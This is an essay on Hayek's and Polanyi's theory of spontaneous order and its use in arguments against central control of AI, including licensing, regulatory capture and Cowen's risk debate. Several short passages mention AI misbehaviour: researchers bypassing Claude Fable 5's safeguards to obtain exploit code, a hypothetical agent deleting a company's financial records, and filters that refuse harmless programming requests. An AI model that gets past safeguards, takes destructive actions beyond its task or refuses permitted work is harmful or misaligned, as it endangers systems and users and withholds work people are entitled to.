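# Spontaneous order as an argument against central control of AI

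## What Hayek and Polanyi meant by spontaneous order

In economics and social philosophy, a spontaneous order is a pattern that nobody designed and that arises as many people pursue their own aims and adjust to one another. Markets and languages are the standard examples. The two writers who did most to develop the idea in the twentieth century were Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist and Nobel laureate, and Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy in middle age. Both argued against central planning, which had many admirers in Britain in the 1930s and 1940s. C. P. Goodman's *A Free Society* traces Polanyi's change of career to a 1935 visit to the Soviet Union, where Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Communist theoretician, told him that science for its own sake would disappear under socialism. The dispute over Soviet planning has faded,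 but writers such as Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer now apply the idea of spontaneous order to artificial intelligence.

### Two kinds of order

Hayek gave his fullest definitions in the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973). As Jakob Mökander (2021) recounts in *On the Limits of Design*, Hayek first defined order in general as a state in which elements are so related that someone who knows part of the whole can form correct expectations about the rest. For example, someone who has spent a week in a town can guess, usually correctly, that the bakery will have bread next Tuesday, even though no office manages the town's bread supply.

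Hayek used the word taxis, or made order, for an order that someone arranges and directs for a purpose, such as a firm or an army. He called a spontaneous order a cosmos. A cosmos has no purpose as a whole, although the people in it have their own. It can also grow more complex than any one person could grasp, whereas a made order can't become much more complex than its directors can keep track of. People in a made order follow specific commands, as when a commander sends a particular soldier to a particular spot. People in a cosmos follow general rules, meaning laws that apply to everyone alike and forbid kinds of conduct without directing particular projects. Under contract law, for example, the same kinds of promise bind everyone, but each person decides what to promise.

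Hayek allowed that a legislature could deliberately write every rule and the order that formed under those rules would still be spontaneous, because nobody would have decided who trades with whom. Real societies also mix spontaneous orders with made ones. Firms, for example, are made orders within a market, and Liberty Fund's *Polanyi and Spontaneous Ordering* quotes the economist Denis Robertson's description of them as "lumps of butter coagulating in a pail of buttermilk". According to Struan Jacobs, in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*, Polanyi thought planning was usually the better way to arrange a small group, and mutual adjustment the only way to arrange a large one.

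### Hayek's argument from knowledge

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that no planner ever has all the facts needed to run an economy, because they are scattered among separate people in often contradictory bits. If a planner did have full information, known preferences, and a complete list of the available means, running the economy would be a problem in logic. Since every economy involves planning, Hayek asked whether one authority or many people should do it. His answer depended on which arrangement would put more of the existing knowledge to use.

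Hayek argued that how well a central authority can use knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. He granted that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose the experts. He thought this was a small part of the problem. The larger part is knowledge of particular times, places and people, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty, or a foreman's knowledge of which machine is idle. Later writers call this dispersed knowledge.

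Hayek thought people could not simply report what they know to a central board. The board would work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter for the decision. Circumstances also change every day. A factory keeps running because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver, and a board that had to hear of the failure and issue an order would act too late.

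Decisions should therefore go to the person on the spot. But she knows little of the world beyond her own workshop. Hayek uses the example of tin to show how much she needs to know. Suppose that someone finds a new use for tin, or that one source of supply disappears. The few people who know of it bid up the price. A can manufacturer on another continent sees only the higher price, but that is enough to make him use less tin or switch to another material. His switch pushes up the price of the substitute, so its users economize too, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for that substitute. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know why, and none of them needs to know which of the two causes was at work.

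Hayek called this a marvel, and said he chose the word to shock readers out of their complacency. But he claimed only that people move in the right direction, not that they reach the perfect adjustment described in textbooks, and he acknowledged that the mechanism works less well as prices become rigid. Prices have another limit, which the tin example leaves out. They reflect only what buyers and sellers gain and give up. If the smelter fouls a river, the losses of people downstream do not enter the price of tin unless a law puts them there. Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it.

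### Polanyi's jigsaw

Polanyi reached similar conclusions by considering how scientists work. In *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) he contrasted them with a group of women shelling peas. The women would shell the same total if each sat in a sealed room. Scientists isolated in this way would soon run out of good problems, because each takes the next problem from what the others have just found.

Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962) compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a team has to finish quickly. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If each gets a duplicate of the whole set, the team does little better than its best member. The helpers do best around one table, where they can all see each piece fitted and look for the next step it makes possible. If a director had to approve each move, the helpers would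 be left waiting and the team would go no faster than the director alone. Scientists follow each other's progress through publication, as the helpers do at the shared table. In a market, people adjust to each other through prices, and Polanyi treated the market as a special case of this broader principle of mutual adjustment.

A jigsaw is close to the most favorable example Polanyi could have picked, because the picture exists before anyone starts, a wrong piece visibly fails to fit, and removing it does no harm. He was also more confident than his historical evidence justified. He recalled that in January 1945 neither he nor Bertrand Russell could name a technical use for relativity, a few months before the atomic bomb became one. This is good evidence that nobody can foresee where basic research will lead, but the bomb itself came out of the Manhattan Project, which was as pure a made order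 as wartime science produced.

Polanyi's other lasting contribution is the idea of tacit knowledge, which people show in what they can do but cannot fully put into words. Dispersed knowledge may be easy to state (the ship leaves half empty on Thursday) and hard to collect only because it is spread among too many people. Tacit knowledge would be hard to collect even with unlimited time and clerks. Polanyi held that nobody can write down the methods of scientific inquiry in full, so apprentices have to learn them from a master, as they would an art.

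### Counting adjustments

Polanyi called an order polycentric when it has many centres of decision that adjust to one another without a single head. In a passage from *The Logic of Liberty*, which Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020) reproduces, he describes how a mathematician can approximate the solution to a polycentric problem when an exact calculation is impossible, by dealing with one centre at a time while treating the others as fixed. Polanyi saw this as a model of how independent people adjust to one another.

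Polanyi also tried to measure how much adjustment a directed body can make. Agnès Festré (2019), in *Michael Polanyi's vision of economics*, reconstructs his comparison from a 1948 article. If a chief has three subordinates, each of whom has three subordinates, each of whom has three more, there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 links between superior and subordinate, or about 1.4 for each of the 27 people at the base. Adding levels raises this ratio only slightly, and it never reaches 1.5. If nine people all adjust directly to one another, there are 9 × 8 = 72 relations, or eight per person, and each additional member raises the number per person by one.

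This flatters the self-adjusting group somewhat, because 72 counts each pair twice, once from either side, while 39 counts each link once. The contrast survives a fairer count, with each pair counted once and groups of equal size:

| People at the base | Links in a pyramid of threes | Links per person | Pairs in a self-adjusting group | Pairs per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 1 |
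| 9 | 12 | 1.33 | 36 | 4 |
| 27 | 39 | 1.44 | 351 | 13 |
| 81 | 120 | 1.48 | 3,240 | 40 |

Polanyi concluded that putting 100,000 firms under one authority would cut the rate of economic adjustment to about 1/100,000 of normal, in a passage that John Bladel quotes in *Against Polanyi-Centrism* (2005). He said the exact figure was unimportant, and it is hard to take literally, because no firm deals with 99,999 others and colleagues in a hierarchy settle many things among themselves. But he was right that capacity per person stays flat under direction and can rise with the number of people under mutual adjustment. As Goodman points out, this argument is separate from Hayek's. Even a centre that knew everything would face more decisions than it could make. However, the table shows only how much adjusting people can do, so a panicking crowd of 27 scores the same as a laboratory of 27.

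Hayek usually gets the credit for the phrase "spontaneous order", but Jacobs credits Polanyi, who was using it by 1948. Hayek first used it in 1960, on two pages, one of which reproduces a passage from Polanyi. Bladel replies that John Stuart Mill used the phrase in the nineteenth century and that the economist Wilhelm Röpke used it in a 1937 textbook. Röpke wrote in German, however, and no English version appeared until 1962, so Polanyi may well have revived the phrase in English. Hayek was already writing about the idea in 1933, when he used the term "spontaneous institutions", and he credited David Hume and Adam Smith with the insight.

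### What the theory needs

Hayek's and Polanyi's arguments both assume good general rules, since neither man thought it enough to leave people alone. In Polanyi's account, participants act on their own initiative under laws that apply uniformly to all, and the market needs enforceable contracts as well as prices. Hayek gave an extreme example in 1973 of how rules can fail to produce a society. If everyone followed a rule of killing any stranger they met, or a rule of running away from them, their behaviour would be perfectly regular but no society could form.

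The participants also need signals that carry the relevant information. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Jan Gogoll (2026) describes a case where they have none. A software developer knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. She sees this as a technical trade-off, no price changes, and the colleagues who worry about privacy never hear of it. The relevant knowledge is dispersed, as in Hayek's essay, but no signal comparable to the price of tin conveys it to others.

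Finally, people must be able to notice errors and correct them. In Polanyi's jigsaw example, others learn of each new step quickly and can readily judge whether it is right. In science, referees and colleagues in neighbouring fields judge new work. Polanyi admitted that they sometimes suppress good work for a time, and he accepted that risk. He noted that Planck's quantum theory took eleven years to gain final acceptance. Science could withstand the delay because a neglected theory can be revived later.

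### Undesigned and harmful

A market under decent law meets all these conditions fairly well, except for externalities. So does a language, which Hayek named as a parallel case. Nobody designed English grammar, and a speaker who gets a word wrong finds out from the listener's reaction.

A traffic jam also fits Hayek's general definition of order. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues reported an experiment in which 22 drivers tried to keep a steady speed on a circular track 230 metres round, with no obstacles. Small variations in speed grew, and soon a jam of stopped cars formed and moved backwards around the track. Anyone who watched for a minute could have predicted where the jam would be next. The drivers had accurate signals, since each could see the car in front, but when one braked a little too hard, the delay fell on those behind.

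A bank run is worse because depositors cause it by responding sensibly. Suppose a hundred people have each deposited £1,000 and the bank has lent the money out for years. If it had to sell its loans this week, it would raise only £60,000. Everyone gets paid as long as they all stay calm. But once they expect a rush, the first sixty in the queue recover everything and the last forty nothing, so each of them does well to run. People learn from the queue that others are withdrawing, and the bank fails because they act on that information. Many governments respond with deposit insurance, which covers all small depositors on the same terms and removes their reason to queue.

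In an arms race, two states may fully understand each other's moves. Each still builds weapons because the other has, and both end up poorer and no safer. Mökander lists nuclear proliferation among the problems where all parties would gain from cooperation but their individual incentives discourage it. No law binds both sides, so the theory's premise about general rules does not hold.

A defender of Hayek can reply that a bank run is the collapse of an order, since most of the people in it see their plans fail. That is a reasonable use of the word, but if only patterns in which plans mostly succeed count as orders, then spontaneous orders are beneficial almost by definition. The question then is whether a given undesigned process will produce one.

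### Buchanan's objection and Hayek's safety rules

The American economist James Buchanan, who admired Hayek, accepted the account of markets as spontaneous orders. But in *Law and the Invisible Hand* (1977), he rejected its extension to the laws and institutions within which markets work. He argued that social evolution does not guarantee that efficient institutions will emerge, and that people may examine the ones they have inherited and agree on better ones.

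Hayek's defenders answer that he never claimed inherited rules were guaranteed to be good, and his texts support them. In the 1945 essay he objected to critics who misrepresented him as saying that the best possible system had arisen by a miracle. He claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain features of the existing system, above all people's freedom to choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge. In 1973 he wrote that law that develops case by case can reach a dead end and need legislation to correct it. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) he remarked that cockroaches have also survived a long time, which gives them no moral value. The defenders add that reformers are as ignorant as everyone else and should change one rule at a time. These points are fair, but they concede most of Buchanan's argument. They leave a presumption in favour of inherited rules,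 and its strength depends on whether bad rules have had the chance to fail and disappear.

Hayek also left the state more room than his reputation suggests. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that a government may prohibit certain poisonous substances or require special precautions in their use, limit working hours and demand sanitary arrangements without harming competition. He asked only whether the gains outweighed the costs. For smoke, noise and deforestation, which cause damage beyond the owner's property, he said that society must find a substitute for the price mechanism. He objected to controls on the prices and quantities of particular goods, and to barriers that close a trade to newcomers. Polanyi went further and wanted the state to fight unemployment by Keynes's methods. In a 1963 text that Festré quotes, he wrote that the market cannot balance social costs and that public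 authorities should do so, even if imperfectly.

The regulations Hayek accepted fit his argument about knowledge better than they might seem to. A legislature that bans arsenic in sweets needs to know that arsenic kills, which is the kind of scientific knowledge he was willing to leave to experts. An official deciding which confectioners may open, and how much each may produce, would need to know every confectioner's premises, staff and customers.

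## The argument applied to AI policy by Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer

Writers who apply Hayek's and Polanyi's work to artificial intelligence (AI) oppose central control of AI, meaning an authority that decides which AI systems companies may build or release. Such an authority could act through licences, an ordered pause, an international body or state ownership. The argument against it has four premises:

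1. Knowledge of AI's uses and harms is dispersed among so many people that no authority can hold it.
2. Nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects.
3. Decentralized actors find and correct errors better than a central body does.
4. Central control brings dangers of its own.

The conclusion is that society should rely on decentralized adaptation under general rules. Firms, users, courts and insurers would adjust to AI as they encounter its effects, without a common plan. The premises are independent, so someone could believe that a well-staffed agency could learn enough to license AI and still not trust it with the power. The economist Tyler Cowen relies mainly on the limits of foresight, while Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two American writers on technology policy, say more about dispersed knowledge and the dangers of control.

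### Chilson's book

Chilson is a computer scientist and lawyer who served as chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. He now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, according to *Reason* magazine. His book *Getting Out of Control* (2021) is mainly about leadership. Its central idea is emergent order, or order with no person or body in control, and his examples include ant colonies, brains, cities and economies. In an interview with the Institute for Humane Studies, he added the wave in a sports stadium and described "spontaneous order" as Hayek's name for the more general idea of emergent order.

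Hayek valued markets because people in them can use their own knowledge for their own ends. The wider term also covers brains and ant colonies. A neuron has no ends, and no one objects when a colony loses thousands of ants. These examples show that complex order doesn't need a controller, but they aren't evidence that such an order will be good for its members.

Chilson sets out six principles of the "emergent mindset":

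- Expect complicated results, even from simple actions.
- Don't try to control what you cannot.
- Be humble.
- Push decisions down close to important information.
- Make yourself better.
- Learn from constraints and choose them well.

The advice on where to place decisions is close to that in Hayek's 1945 essay. Chilson included self-improvement and constraints because believers in emergent order can become fatalistic. He wants leaders to seek influence where they can't have control. A manager, for instance, can make a meeting compulsory but can't make anyone pay attention. She can set a good example and improve the organization's structures and the feedback it gets.

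Chilson says his time in government taught him how little control regulators have over complex problems. His newsletter post *'Getting Out of Control' available September 23* notes that the book's two policy case studies are privacy and content moderation. No chapter title mentions AI, and he made his case against AI licensing later. A reader could accept all six principles and still favour some licences, since a licence is also a constraint that a society can choose well or badly.

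### Chilson's later case against licences

In 2023 Chilson and Thierer wrote a paper against an "FDA for algorithms". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before a company may sell it in the United States. The idea came back in 2026, when the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that companies should have to prove advanced models safe before releasing them. A post on Chilson's newsletter, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, replied with the history of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The public blames the agency when a drug harms people but rarely notices the patients who die waiting, so officials tend to delay approval. The post adds that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while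 AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

This counts only one kind of error and leaves out the harm from approving dangerous drugs. In the early 1960s the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The post's stronger point is that a general-purpose model, unlike a pill, has no single use for which to test it. Daniel Carpenter (2024), a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, also thinks that a simple version of drug-style approval would suit frontier AI (the most capable models) poorly, because the product is hard to define and nobody can state the odds of some harms.

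Supporters of licensing reply that it is normal in dangerous industries. The AI Now Institute quotes Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who cite air travel, power generation and banking. But regulators in those industries have long records of crashes and bank failures to learn from.

### Is alignment like planning an economy?

Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, made the comparison with Hayek explicit in *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (2026), an essay in the magazine City Journal about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human goals and values. He sees similarities to the socialist calculation debate, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) summarize in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy would have no real prices for capital goods and so could not use them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner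 answered that a planning board could set the prices, and Hayek replied that the board would never have the data. Thierer thinks that people who want governments to guarantee alignment are again treating society as a mathematical problem. He asks whose values the systems would follow and who would impose them.

The comparison conflates making an AI model do what its user asked with planning an economy. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to tidy a shared folder and the agent deletes the company's financial records. Everyone involved would agree that the agent failed, whatever their values. The engineers who fix it need to understand one system, which they can copy and test as often as they like. Lange's board would have needed to know the wants and circumstances of millions of people, which changed daily. Making a model do what its user asked is more like making a bridge stand up, although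 engineers understand bridges better than they understand models. Some of the knowledge they lack is still undiscovered, rather than scattered among people like shippers and foremen.

Thierer's comparison works better for deciding what a model should do when people disagree, for instance about how frankly it should discuss drugs. One rulebook for hundreds of millions of users is a kind of central plan whether a government or a company writes it, but Thierer warns mainly about governments. He also needs a further argument to show that governments should stay out because nobody can write down human values as an equation. If nobody can specify what a powerful system should do, that is also a reason to be careful about building one.

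### Which policies the argument covers

Thierer's list of threats includes moratoria, "kill switches", nationalization, government "golden shares" in leading companies, and licensing. Other AI policies require much less of officials. Policies can usefully be sorted by what an official would have to know, and by whether she would rule on one project or on a kind of conduct.

| Policy | What the authority has to judge | Does the argument apply? |
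|---|---|---|
| State ownership | What to build, for whom and when | Fully |
| Licences at officials' discretion | Whether one model's benefits outweigh its harms | Fully |
| Licences with a published test | Whether a model has a specified dangerous ability | Partly: experts can judge this, but delay and lobbying remain |
| Ordered pause | Whether to forgo a whole class of models for a time | Partly: it can bind everyone alike, but it stops discovery |
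| Compulsory audits | Whether a firm follows stated safety practices | Weakly, unless auditors dictate the practices |
| Disclosure | Which facts firms must publish | Hardly: it spreads knowledge |
| Liability | Whether past conduct caused a particular harm | No: courts hear the local facts |

The pause is an awkward case for Hayek's followers because a law against training any model above a set size has the form of a general rule. It doesn't single out a firm or direct any project, so opponents can't dismiss it as a command. They have to argue that its drawbacks, including the loss of uses nobody has thought of yet, outweigh the risk it removes.

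Liability fits the spontaneous-order argument best. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the existing law of contracts, injuries and crimes can handle most of the problems AI raises, because an act such as fraud is still illegal when someone uses a chatbot to commit it. Judges adapt such law case by case, whereas a legislature that writes rules for a particular technology has to guess how that technology will develop. Chilson's newsletter also accepts voluntary testing, common standards, information-sharing and rapid responses to concrete threats.

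Thierer also objects to the more than 1,800 AI bills that state legislators have proposed, which he calls a patchwork. This objection is in tension with a preference for decentralization, since fifty legislatures trying different rules is a polycentric arrangement. He could reply that a company selling one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state, whose rules then govern everyone else. That is a good reason to have one national rule in some areas, but it supports centralization.

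### A designed laboratory and an undesigned network

The premise that knowledge is dispersed fits the uses of AI well. A night nurse, for example, may know that a triage tool misjudges her elderly patients long before any ministry does. The premise fits the building of frontier models less well, because a frontier laboratory is a made order inside a market, with managers who assign staff and choose release dates. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that so few firms build these models that the law can follow their work without a large increase in the state's capacity. This is a significant concession, because Ball opposes a centralized regulator.

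Engineers at an AI laboratory choose the data and objective for training a network, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. Ball compares such networks to biological systems and doubts that anyone will ever understand or control them perfectly. A network resembles Hayek's cosmos because nobody designed it in detail, but its parts are not people pursuing their own aims under common laws. It belongs in Chilson's wider class of emergent orders, and Hayek's reasons for trusting markets don't apply to it.

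An inspector with full access to the laboratory would therefore still not know everything the model could do, and outsiders will discover some of it. The laboratory also makes central decisions of its own. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the safety filters on its model Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, a trade-off that applied to all of the model's users.

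### If headquarters can learn what the shopkeeper knows

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise the harder objection that AI may let one body gather knowledge that used to be dispersed. In one of their examples, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, who each choose how much effort to put into learning their neighbourhood's tastes. A manager's effort depends on her share of the eventual gains. Owning the café strengthens her bargaining position because she could fall back on it if talks with headquarters failed.

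In their model, λ is the factor by which the return on a manager's effort rises when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of the ordinary return that she could obtain on her own. Headquarters and the managers divide the gains according to the Shapley value, under which each party's share depends on what it adds to every possible coalition. Apart from a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. It always strengthens the incentive of headquarters, so above that threshold it is better overall. If a manager could obtain a fifth of the ordinary return alone, central direction would have to raise the return by more than 60 per cent to exceed the threshold.

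They then add Hayek's point by supposing that the manager can't pass on what she knows and that the ovens are useless without it. Headquarters now gains nothing from owning the ovens, while the manager works harder if she owns them, so local ownership is better. AI can undo this result by turning her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, for instance, can learn from sales data that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream. Polanyi saw the 72 relations among nine people as a strength, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat them as a drawback because someone has to maintain them, and a headquarters needs only nine.

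Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A café owner whose AI provides expertise in marketing and supply chains may no longer need to belong to a chain. Goldfarb also rightly questions drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of firms. Unlike a national planning board, Walmart faces competitors and can go bankrupt. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, similarly argues that AI planning works best inside organizations that operate in a competitive market.

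Other Hayekians, such as Martinelli (2024) in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, reply that economic knowledge is often tacit and tied to a person's situation. Machine learning has weakened this reply, because it is good at picking up from examples what nobody can put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts and eye-tracking.

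A better reply is that much of the relevant knowledge doesn't exist yet. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) points out that Hayek was mainly concerned with adaptation to change, and so with creating information as much as using it. Walmart's tills record what people bought, but to find out whether people want a new kind of shop, someone has to open one and risk losing money. Most uses of AI also have to be tried before anyone knows whether people want them, so the premise about knowledge holds up well for them. It is weaker for specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a power company's computers, which a small team of experts can test.

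### Regulatory capture

Even an authority with enough knowledge can do great harm. Acemoglu's example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible.

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates, is a milder but more common danger. Dickinson explains that a few large firms may gain a lot from a rule that costs each member of the public very little, so the firms lobby harder. Agencies also rely on these firms for expertise. According to Chilson's newsletter, large companies can survive paperwork and delays that would put a start-up out of business. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get rules that suit it.

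Lobbying can also produce too little regulation. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reports that over 100 companies signed a July 2026 letter from Nvidia's chief executive against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. The letter may be right, but some signatories have money at stake. Regulatory capture is a good reason to prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, but a weaker reason to have no rules.

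### The removal of two models in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. The order stated that its testing section did not authorize compulsory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on computer defence.

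On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it cut off every user. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

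The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out the two accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the findings minor. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's letter gave no details to check it against.

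On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to future models. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

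A post on Chilson's newsletter, *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, compares the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone, without explanation, to stop drinking milk. Thierer, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, called it a significant escalation in the centralization of control. They have a strong case. The order was a command about two products of one company, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and it rested on no published standard. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases. Officials writing a rule for the whole industry would have had to face that consequence.

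The episode is weaker evidence against a licensing law, because the United States had no such law and officials instead used a power meant for something else. Rozenshtein thinks they probably relied on export regulations, which allow the department to impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and he doubts that remote use of a model clearly counts as an export. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball points out that the real FDA must explain a refusal in writing, on grounds set by statute, and that companies can appeal.

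The post on Chilson's newsletter ends with a call for Congress to pass a statute with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control. Anthropic also wants a statute, but one that lets the government block unsafe releases. According to the post, the company will probably end up with the licensing regime it wanted all along.

### Private regulators

In 2025, Ball proposed a way to have rules without a single regulator. The government would authorize several private bodies to certify frontier AI developers, and developers could choose whether to take part. Certified firms would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who separates questions to be decided democratically, such as how much catastrophic risk to accept, from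 the technical work of staying within that limit.

The weak point of Ball's scheme is that developers could choose a lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings soon failed. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing on leniency. But his scheme also rules out some of the lawsuits that might expose a careless certifier, and a person robbed by a fraudster using a certified model could lose the chance to claim damages from its developer.

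## Tyler Cowen's predictions of decentralized adaptation

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, bases most of his case for decentralized adaptation on the second of the four premises, that nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects. He made the case in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Cowen 2023), a March post on his blog that the online magazine The Free Press later reprinted. In 2024 he nevertheless made a series of predictions about AI, some of which can now be checked.

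### The case for taking the plunge

Cowen notes that since the Second World War, American dominance of much of the world has kept most Americans physically safe, and no truly radical technology has upset their lives. He expects AI to be such a technology, and he thinks events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end their physical safety.

Cowen's next example is the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and Cowen says the same of the people who first used fire and fossil fuels. He argues that people can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but nobody can forecast its medium- or long-term effects. Even so, he thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have the press.

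Cowen concludes that "radical agnosticism" is the right response to forecasts about AI and that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He declines to argue with pessimists on their own terms because he thinks such arguing misleads them. Describing how a society would hold together after a great change is much harder than describing its destruction, which takes one word ("boom!"). People who reason about the future from scratch therefore grow gloomier the longer they continue. He says that at some point they should defer to their "inner Hayekian."

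Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option because the stable period is ending anyway, so the question is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other dangers and a longer spell of American dominance. He sees no prospect of an international agreement to slow down, since governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization, and he thinks waiting would only produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He argues that a decentralized society should "take the plunge". He still supports work on alignment, and has paid for some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

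The historical examples are less reassuring than they look. People can only look back on technologies they survived, so the record would contain no human extinction whether past risks were tiny or humanity was lucky.

### An alien starship

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accused Cowen of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which means reasoning from "nobody can predict anything about this" to "it'll be fine". In his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he tries three versions of the argument in search of a stronger one. His test case is a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but few people would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

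Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill humanity, so only strong evidence should raise the estimate of risk. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on what one counts. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent species succeeded an older one in the human family tree. The older species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. The second comparison is loose, since *Homo habilis* did not deliberately create *Homo erectus*, but Cowen gives no reason to prefer the first.

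Or perhaps extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 per cent chance. The aliens, for example, might be scientists, missionaries or long dead. By this method, anyone could halve the estimated risk by thinking up another hundred outcomes. The remaining possibility is that a risk counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander says doctors reasoned this way about the new coronavirus when they found no studies of whether it spread between people and told the public to relax.

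Alexander's own rule has a similar problem. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance of being true. That number comes from counting two possibilities, true and false, and he has just shown that counting possibilities is a poor way to get a probability. But his estimate that AI has a 33 per cent chance of causing human extinction doesn't depend on the rule, because he reached it by thinking about AI, which is what he wants Cowen to do.

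### Comparing one gamble with another

Cowen's best defence is that he compares risky courses of action with each other and never inferred safety from ignorance. He made this clearer in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked whether uncertainty about AI was also a reason for worry. Cowen agreed that it always is, and said he would be more worried if AI were the only risk. But people face many dangers at once, and AI may help with the others, so he thinks more intelligence will probably make humanity safer on balance. He called humanity's long bet on intelligence a gamble he would take.

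This framing is sensible, but it needs numbers, or at least a ranking. Suppose civilization has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing this century without AI, and AI would remove a quarter of that risk. Then AI makes collapse less likely only if its own dangers add less than 5 percentage points. Someone who thinks they add one point should go ahead, while someone who shares Alexander's estimate should not, and radical agnosticism provides no basis for choosing between them.

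The comparison also leaves out the choice of how fast to proceed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to the passage about the plane that if everyone has to fly eventually, he would get to work on airplane safety. Cowen has to reply that a delay would give China the lead. That may be true, but it is a medium-term forecast about a radical technology, and Cowen says nobody can make such forecasts.

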